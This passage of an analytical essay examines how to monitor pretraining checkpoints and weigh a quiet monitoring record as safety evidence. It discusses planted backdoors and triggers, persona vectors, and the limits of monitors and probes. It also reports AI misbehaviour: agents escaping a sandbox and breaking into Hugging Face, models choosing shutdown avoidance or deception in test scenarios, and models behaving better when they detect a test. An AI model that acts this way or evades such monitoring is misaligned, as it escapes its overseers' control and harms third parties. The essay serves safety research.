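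They then fine-tuned larger models to answer questions with eight documents in the context, and varied how many were relevant. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer. A proof in the same paper shows that a longer context can't increase the minimum amount of information the weights must store to reach a given error rate, since a model can ignore the extra tokens. The proof doesn't show that training finds this minimum.

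For a monitor, this means that cheap, short probes can pick up some side effects of long-context training. A team could track closed-book questions, and questions whose context contains a false answer, at thousands of examples per checkpoint. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared only finished models, however, so it isn't known whether these side effects appear abruptly. The team would still need real long contexts for anything that happens only in them. With ten documents of a million tokens, it could sign this:

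None of our ten documents of a million tokens each showed an abrupt change between any two checkpoints of the long-context phase. For any given interval between checkpoints, with 95% confidence, such a change affected at most 26% of documents of this kind. For contexts of 1,000 tokens, the corresponding limit is 0.03%. Our checkpoints from before the long-context phase are not evidence about million-token inputs.

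### Dispositions

A language model that has only been through pretraining, known as a base model, continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a villain's speech, it writes more villainy, and if it is a complaint to a helpful shop assistant, it writes a polite reply. There is no single character to measure, because the model's conduct depends on the role that the prompt sets up. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, use the term "alignment prior" for the range of aligned and misaligned behaviour a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a particular role. (Aligned behaviour is, roughly, behaviour that fits what its developers and users intend.)

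The next-token loss barely registers a change in this range. Suppose that in 30% of passages where an AI system faces a certain choice, it makes the harmful one. A model that expects this 10% of the time has an average loss of 0.76 nats on the deciding token, and one that expects it 30% of the time has 0.61. Now suppose that such passages make up one in 100,000 and each has one deciding token in 500. Learning the right proportion lowers the average loss by

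0.15 × (1/100,000) × (1/500) = 3 × 10⁻⁹ nats

This is less than one three-millionth of a normal fluctuation of 0.01. And the loss rewards the model for matching how often characters in the text behave badly, not for having any particular character.

Some dispositions can't be measured during pretraining. Souly and colleagues explain that they could not test a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a base model continues harmful text with or without the trigger. The trigger's effect would show only after further training had taught the model to refuse.

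Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data with longer contexts, a stage known as midtraining. They trained one model on unfiltered data and another on data with most text about AI removed. They trained two more on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

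They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving a developer. The scenarios came from articles and textbooks about AI safety, and only those from articles had matching synthetic documents.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
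| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents about good behaviour had a large effect, including on scenarios that they didn't cover. The evidence that text about bad behaviour makes models worse is weaker. The rise from 45% to 51% did not carry over to the textbook scenarios, and both figures are hard to distinguish from the 50% that a model would score by choosing at random. Each condition also had only one trained model.

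The results also depended on the wording of the questions. Across eight prompt variants, the standard error for the unfiltered model was about 2 percentage points, which implies that individual variants typically differed from the average by about 6 points. With 2,671 article scenarios, the choice of scenarios would add a standard error of only about 1 point, so adding wordings would improve the measurement more than adding scenarios.

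The effects of pretraining partly survived when the researchers fine-tuned every model in the same way, on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. Even with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on added documents about bad behaviour, which was the worst of the four before fine-tuning, did better than the unfiltered model afterwards. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. A checkpoint's score before fine-tuning therefore does not reliably predict how it will compare with other models afterwards.

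Tice and colleagues also tracked the base models during midtraining, saving a checkpoint about every 8.4 billion tokens. Most reached their final rate of misaligned choices early in this stage. The model trained with documents about bad behaviour became markedly less misaligned over the first interval, although the proportion of such documents had not changed, and the researchers could not explain why. Midtraining introduced a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so some of the change may reflect the model learning the test format. Either way, the measured disposition changed substantially between neighbouring checkpoints.

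Dispositions can also leave traces in activations. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue stories about characters with the trait and characters with its opposite, and used another language model to discard incoherent or unsuitable continuations. They then subtracted the average activations for one kind of character from those for the other to get a direction called a persona vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations made its writing show more of the trait.

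These vectors were usable after about 0.22% of pretraining, which would be 2.2 billion tokens in the team's trillion-token run, before its first checkpoint. Some may form even earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherent text. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour trait had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints still worked on the model after all its later training. Results were similar in another open model, Apertus-8B.

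After their early onset, trait vectors seem to change gradually. The cosine similarity between a trait's vector and its final version started at about 0.3 and rose steadily, with the largest changes early on. Later checkpoints were further apart, so a short-lived change between them could have gone unnoticed. A persona vector shows only that the model can express a trait, not how often it will. Vectors sometimes worked just as well at checkpoints where the model rarely expressed the trait when prompted, so behaviour alone can understate what the model has learned.

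Moskvoretskii and colleagues take their results as support for the view that later training brings out characters that pretraining has already formed. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that fine-tuning could settle on either an aligned character or one that only appears to be aligned, because pretraining text contains several versions of an AI assistant, including many discussions of deceptive ones. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but there is direct evidence that a specific tendency can stay hidden. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues found that a tendency they had planted stayed low after pretraining and surfaced after ordinary fine-tuning, while benchmarks on clean inputs did not reveal it.

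The best probe for dispositions would therefore have two parts. The team would give every checkpoint the same scenarios, in several roles and many wordings, and then fine-tune copies of some checkpoints with one fixed recipe and test those as well. Ten copies would probably be affordable for a small model, but fine-tuning ten copies of a very large one would be expensive. A different recipe might bring out something else, and a trigger that nobody tries would stay hidden in every copy. If the results were quiet, the team could sign this:

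"We tested every checkpoint in the role of an AI assistant on the same 4,174 scenarios, using eight wordings. The share of misaligned choices never changed by more than ten percentage points between neighbouring checkpoints. We fine-tuned copies of ten checkpoints with the same recipe, and their scores also differed by no more than ten points. We make no claim about other roles, other fine-tuning or untested triggers."

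## How much weight can a quiet record carry as safety evidence?

The statements the team could sign about rare domains, long contexts and dispositions describe what the team measured. But someone deciding whether to release the model wants to know how likely it is to be dangerous given those measurements.

A quiet record may carry some weight, because a safety case doesn't have to establish (c), that nothing changed on any input. It only has to show that the system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers usually argue that a system is safe under stated conditions and when people use it as intended. A bridge can be acceptably safe without being able to survive every possible load. But Long also argues that these methods run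 into unsolved scientific problems as soon as anyone applies them to advanced AI. Pretraining raises one such problem, because the conditions of use are often still undecided.

### From a quiet record to a probability

Suppose that before looking at the results, the team thinks there is a 10% chance that the run contained a dangerous change. The catch rate is the probability that the probes would raise an alarm if such a change had occurred.

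Suppose a dangerous change happens in 100 of 1,000 pretraining runs, and harmless runs never set off an alarm. If the probes catch 30% of the dangerous changes, they miss 70. That leaves 970 quiet records, about 7% of them from dangerous runs. If the probes catch 95%, they miss only 5, and about 0.6% of the 905 quiet records come from dangerous runs.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If p is the probability before looking, c is the catch rate, and f is the chance of an alarm in a harmless run, then the probability of a dangerous change after a quiet record is

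p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table gives this probability when f is zero.

| Catch rate | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7% | 7.2% | 41% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Someone who initially puts the chance of a transition at 50%, then sees a quiet record from probes that catch 95% of transitions, is still nearly as worried as someone who put the chance at 5% and has seen no record. The record can't settle a disagreement about the starting probability, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

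False alarms weaken the evidence from a quiet record. If 100 of 1,000 runs are dangerous, and harmless and dangerous runs both set off alarms 30% of the time, then 70 dangerous runs and 630 harmless ones leave quiet records. A run with a quiet record therefore still has a 10% chance of being dangerous.

Real runs contain harmless transitions, such as the formation of induction heads, so a record with no alarms would be unusual. A "quiet" record probably means that the team found an innocent explanation for every alarm. Suppose the probes raise an alarm for 95% of dangerous changes, but the team explains away one in five of those alarms. The team then catches only 76% of dangerous changes, and the probability that one occurred despite a quiet record is 2.6% instead of 0.6%.

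An overall catch rate also averages over different kinds of change. Suppose 30% of possible dangerous changes are of kinds that the team listed and wrote probes for, and the probes catch 95% of those and none of the rest. The overall catch rate is 28.5%, and the probability of a dangerous change after a quiet record is 7.4%. About 98% of that remaining probability comes from kinds that nobody listed. If the team improves its probes until they catch 99% of the listed kinds, the probability falls only to 7.2%. If it instead extends the list to cover 60% of possible dangerous changes and still catches 95% of those, the probability falls to 4.6%.

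### Where a catch rate could come from

To measure a catch rate, researchers need runs in which they know a change happened. They can plant a change, as Souly and colleagues did with their 250 documents, and check whether the probes detect it.

Suppose the team plants 20 changes and the probes catch all of them. By the exact version of the rule of three, the team can say with 95% confidence that the catch rate for such changes is at least 86%. To raise that bound to 95%, it would need to catch 59 out of 59, or 92 out of 93 if it allows for one miss. Pretraining 59 large models would be too expensive, but one run could contain many planted changes, like the combined experiments in *Train Once, Answer All*. The team could also use smaller models if it has reason to think the catch rate carries over to larger ones.

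A catch rate measured on planted changes describes only those changes. If the people who wrote the probes also choose what to plant, the probes will probably do well, because both come from the same list of worries. Having a separate group plant changes in secret would be a fairer test, but the catch rate would still describe only what that group thought of. Nobody seems to have measured a catch rate for changes that no one anticipated. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a probe set without the planted string would have had a catch rate of about zero.

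A second approach is to estimate the catch rate from known natural transitions. For example, the team could remove every probe that tests for repeated text, rerun the rest on old checkpoints, and see whether any result still changes when induction heads form. In this case the average loss would still show the change. But researchers know about induction heads partly because the change was big enough to find, so a catch rate based on known transitions is probably too high for unknown ones.

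Developers have published some results of this kind for systems that monitor an AI model's actions, but not for pretraining probes. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which a model had pursued misaligned actions, adding new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity.

A second replay used the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new monitoring would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI knew about both sets of events when it tested its safeguards on them,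 so the replays show that it had learned from its mistakes but not that it would catch new ones.

A better test came in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error and the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. This is the only known incident. Even if it were a random trial, it would show only, with 95% confidence, that the monitoring catches more than 5% of such incidents, and any incident it missed might not have been counted.

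### Would a dangerous change be large, small or gradual?

The catch rate also depends on what dangerous changes look like during training, and researchers disagree about that. Timaeus, a research organisation founded in 2023, works on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a network as it trains. Its founders hoped that finding and understanding transitions would lead to tools that prevent dangerous abilities and values from developing. When they announced the organisation, they said they considered the strongest criticism of their programme to be that nobody yet knew how common transitions were, or "whether they make a good target for alignment". They added that there might be transitions that simple probes can't detect.

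In the discussion that followed, a Timaeus researcher said that if there are many transitions, they probably come in a range of sizes, and researchers will find the largest first. Induction heads are at the large end because they change how the whole network computes. The transitions in which toy models learn to pack more features into their activations than they have dimensions are at the small end. The researcher compared studying the small ones to physics at very short distances, which needs more powerful instruments. The danger for the programme was a gap between a few big transitions that are easy to see and the ones that matter for alignment, which would all be small enough to need a lot of compute or very sophisticated methods.

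Critics questioned whether anybody had shown true phase transitions outside toy networks. An S-shaped loss curve can also arise when an ability needs two components that speed each other up, as in Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues' analysis of sparse attention. On this account, induction heads produce such a curve without anything that a physicist would call a phase transition.

In reply, the Timaeus researcher distinguished two meanings of the term. In a dynamical transition, one critical point of the loss (a place where the slope is zero) influences the path of training for a while, and then another does. In a Bayesian transition, the idealised learner of singular learning theory switches from one region of weights to another. The researcher accepted that nobody had established Bayesian transitions in realistic networks, but was reasonably confident that they exist.

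The theory also predicts a Bayesian switch only if the later region has a lower loss and a higher LLC. If both are lower, the learner prefers the later region however much data it has, so no switch occurs. The stage in which Hoogland and colleagues saw the LLC fall therefore doesn't fit the Bayesian theory easily. A rapid change in how a model computes something can be dangerous whatever its cause, so for a monitoring team this mismatch matters mainly for how far to trust a theory that predicts which statistics will move.

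The other objection is more serious for monitoring. One critic of the five-stage results expected safety-relevant behaviours to be spread over a large share of the weights, so a model would learn them either without any transition or through so many tiny ones that the total looks messy. The critic was more open to the idea that researchers could use the LLC to decide where to look, as long as a run contains a manageable number of transitions.

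These positions imply different catch rates. The table compares two hypothetical worlds. In both, the probes catch 95% of large transitions, 10% of small ones and no gradual changes, and the team initially assigns a 10% probability to danger.

| Share of dangerous changes that are... | Large | Small | Gradual | Catch rate | Probability after a quiet record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to what Timaeus hoped | 80% | 10% | 10% | 77% | 2.5% |
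| Closer to what the critics expected | 20% | 40% | 40% | 23% | 7.9% |

The zero for gradual changes applies only if the team looks just for jumps. If it also tracks each score's level from the start of training, the same probes can reveal an ability that develops slowly.

The two sides also disagreed about how long transitions last. The critic guessed that all known transitions take up at least about 5% of a run on a logarithmic scale of steps. In a trillion-token run with about 30,000 steps, the step count would then grow by a factor of at least about 1.7 during each transition, so one that began at 300 billion tokens would end at around 500 billion or later. The team saved a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens, so a transition would hardly ever fall entirely between two checkpoints. But the guess is based only on transitions that people have found, and slow transitions are easier to find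 than fast ones when checkpoints are widely spaced.

Evidence since then hasn't settled the dispute. In early 2024, Timaeus reported that its first four months of research had significantly reduced its doubts about how common transitions are and whether researchers can detect them. A summary of its 2024 work, co-written by Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who established the research agenda, described applying techniques from singular learning theory to models with billions of parameters. Murfet has argued that training and test performance are "lagging indicators of phase transitions", meaning that a measure of the weights can change first. Hoogland and colleagues found that heads began to connect before the model's outputs changed, which supports this claim.

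None of this shows that changes relevant to safety are large. The more recent evidence on dispositions is limited but leans towards the critics. The trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied and the response that Souly and colleagues planted both changed mostly gradually. Tice and colleagues did see a large shift in misaligned choices between two neighbouring checkpoints, but it may have come partly from the test format. All of these studies also covered only behaviours that researchers had decided to measure.

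### What developers and governments ask for during training

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published early guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They call for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

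The guidelines don't cover pretraining. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include manual reviews of training data, tamper-proof records of what agents do, thresholds that block a run if the model too often recognises that it is being tested, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. In a measure close to checkpoint testing, developers would use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own sandboxes and find gaps, which tests the sandbox as much as the model.

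In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the guidelines a good list to aspire to, but worries about "the enumeration pattern" in the part about residual risk. He doubts that carrying out every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The catch rate had the same problem, since answering every listed question still leaves unlisted ones unanswered.

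OpenAI went further in November with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. It also asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Because OpenAI can't yet rely fully on that evidence, it depends more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and believes frontier models should train without live internet access. This is sensible when the catch rate is low, because a sandbox limits the damage from a dangerous change even if no one notices it.

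OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three Tracked Categories of dangerous capabilities that the company tests for: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it. Areas that don't yet meet the criteria, including deliberate underperformance on tests, go into a research category. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the highest threshold, Critical, needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it. The tests can therefore trigger action before release, but only for categories that OpenAI has named and can measure.

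Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Thezvi reads the policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time. The policy also provides for outside review of the reports. It no longer requires Anthropic to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

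Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to a claim about unlisted changes. In it, Anthropic argues that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, based on its experience with earlier models, training processes it designed to be adversarial, the specific way it trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment. Each of these four arguments alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

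Combining four weaker arguments into a stronger one is reasonable if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting probability of misalignment is 10% and each argument has a 50% chance of exposing it if it exists. If the four are independent and none exposes anything, the probability falls to 0.7%. If all four would miss the same cases, it falls only to 5.3%.

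Anthropic makes a weaker claim about severe misalignment that depends on context, arguing only that its expected harm is low, not that it is unlikely to exist. The evidence on triggers doesn't support a much stronger claim. Anthropic lists as limitations that some forms of this misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Such sudden changes would also make experience with earlier, smaller models a poor guide.

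Governments ask for less detail about training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risk under California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act. The assessments cover released models and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around human oversight. A checkpoint halfway through pretraining falls into neither group. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements.

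None of these developers or governments claims, or requires anyone to show, that nothing changed during training, but testing at intermediate points is common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the usual testing times as before deployment, during training and after deployment.

Outside researchers may soon be able to check some of this work. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, they can get access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion (covertly working against the developer's intentions), that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and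 that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. All four concern a single danger, but assessing the first involves looking for its cause in the training process, which doesn't depend on choosing the right input. Another assessor, Goodfire, will work on monitoring training runs by analysing model internals.

### Evidence that reaches where probes don't

A second source of evidence is most useful when it catches changes that the probes miss. Suppose the probability of a dangerous change starts at 10%, and the probes and another method each catch 30% of such changes. A quiet record from the probes lowers the probability to 7.2%. A quiet record from the other method leaves it at 7.2% if both catch the same changes, lowers it to 5.2% if they are independent, and lowers it to 4.3% if they never catch the same change. Even if all the methods were independent, it would take seven, including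 the probes, to bring the probability below 1%.

Training computes the loss on each passage before the model learns from it, so unless the corpus contains copies, each passage is also a test on unseen text. Most of these losses are recorded only as part of a batch average. A trillion-token run has about 488 million passages of 2,048 tokens, and storing a four-byte loss for each would take about 2 gigabytes.

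A region that makes up one passage in a million of the training mix would supply about 488 loss measurements over the run, or about five between neighbouring checkpoints. If the losses on passages within the region have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the difference between the averages of two groups of five has a standard error of about 0.3 nats, so a fall of 2 nats would be about six standard errors.

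But each passage gives only one measurement, so there are no curves to cluster as Kangaslahti and colleagues do. The team has to compare passages and decide which belong together, and any region it fails to group stays hidden in the average. The method also can't test inputs that never occur in the training mix, and it barely detects dispositions.

A team can search the training data for what a model might learn before the model learns it. This is one of the few methods that could find a planted trigger, because the documents containing the trigger are in the corpus even if no probe includes it. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that both AI agents and people review training data, though for reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

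Planted documents are hard to find in a large corpus. Suppose a classifier flags all 250 planted documents, each counted as one passage, but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the corpus's 488 million passages, or about 488,000. Someone who reads 1,000 flagged passages at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one planted document. Searchers also have to know what to look for, and a model can gain a dangerous ability by combining harmless facts from a corpus with nothing alarming in it.

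Search results can also mislead. A search would probably have flagged the documents about badly behaved AI that Tice and colleagues added, but the model trained on them did better after fine-tuning than the unfiltered one.

In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), adversarial auditing is one of three approaches, alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and use. Auditors try to provoke bad behaviour, and can choose each question after seeing earlier answers. Because they test the model after all its training, they can find a disposition that pretraining left hidden and fine-tuning brought out, whether it developed gradually or abruptly.

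An audit is also a good way to measure a catch rate, since a developer can plant a behaviour in a copy of the model without telling the auditors. But if a trigger is an arbitrary string, following up on earlier answers doesn't help auditors find it, as Srivastava's construction with scattered triggers shows. A model may also behave better in a test than in use if it can distinguish the two. An audit can't give an early warning, because it happens after the developer has paid for the training run.

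Monitoring a model in use records how it handles the questions people ask, which are the ones that matter. OpenAI uses several layers of monitoring. According to Business Today, activation classifiers look for patterns inside the model, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read full transcripts to decide whether a person should intervene.

If 100 million randomly chosen sessions produce no alarm, the team can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 3 in 100 million would set one off. This bound is far tighter than any probe set could give, but it limits only the rate of alarms. If the monitor recognises only half of the harmful sessions, the limit on harm is twice as high, and if it doesn't recognise a type of harm at all, the record gives no limit on how often that harm occurs. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it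 writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning.

The record also doesn't exist yet when a developer decides on the first release, and even one harmful session may be unacceptable if the harm can't be undone. A developer can collect some of the record by letting employees use the model before the public does. But employees are a small and unusual group of users, and most aren't trying to misuse the model.
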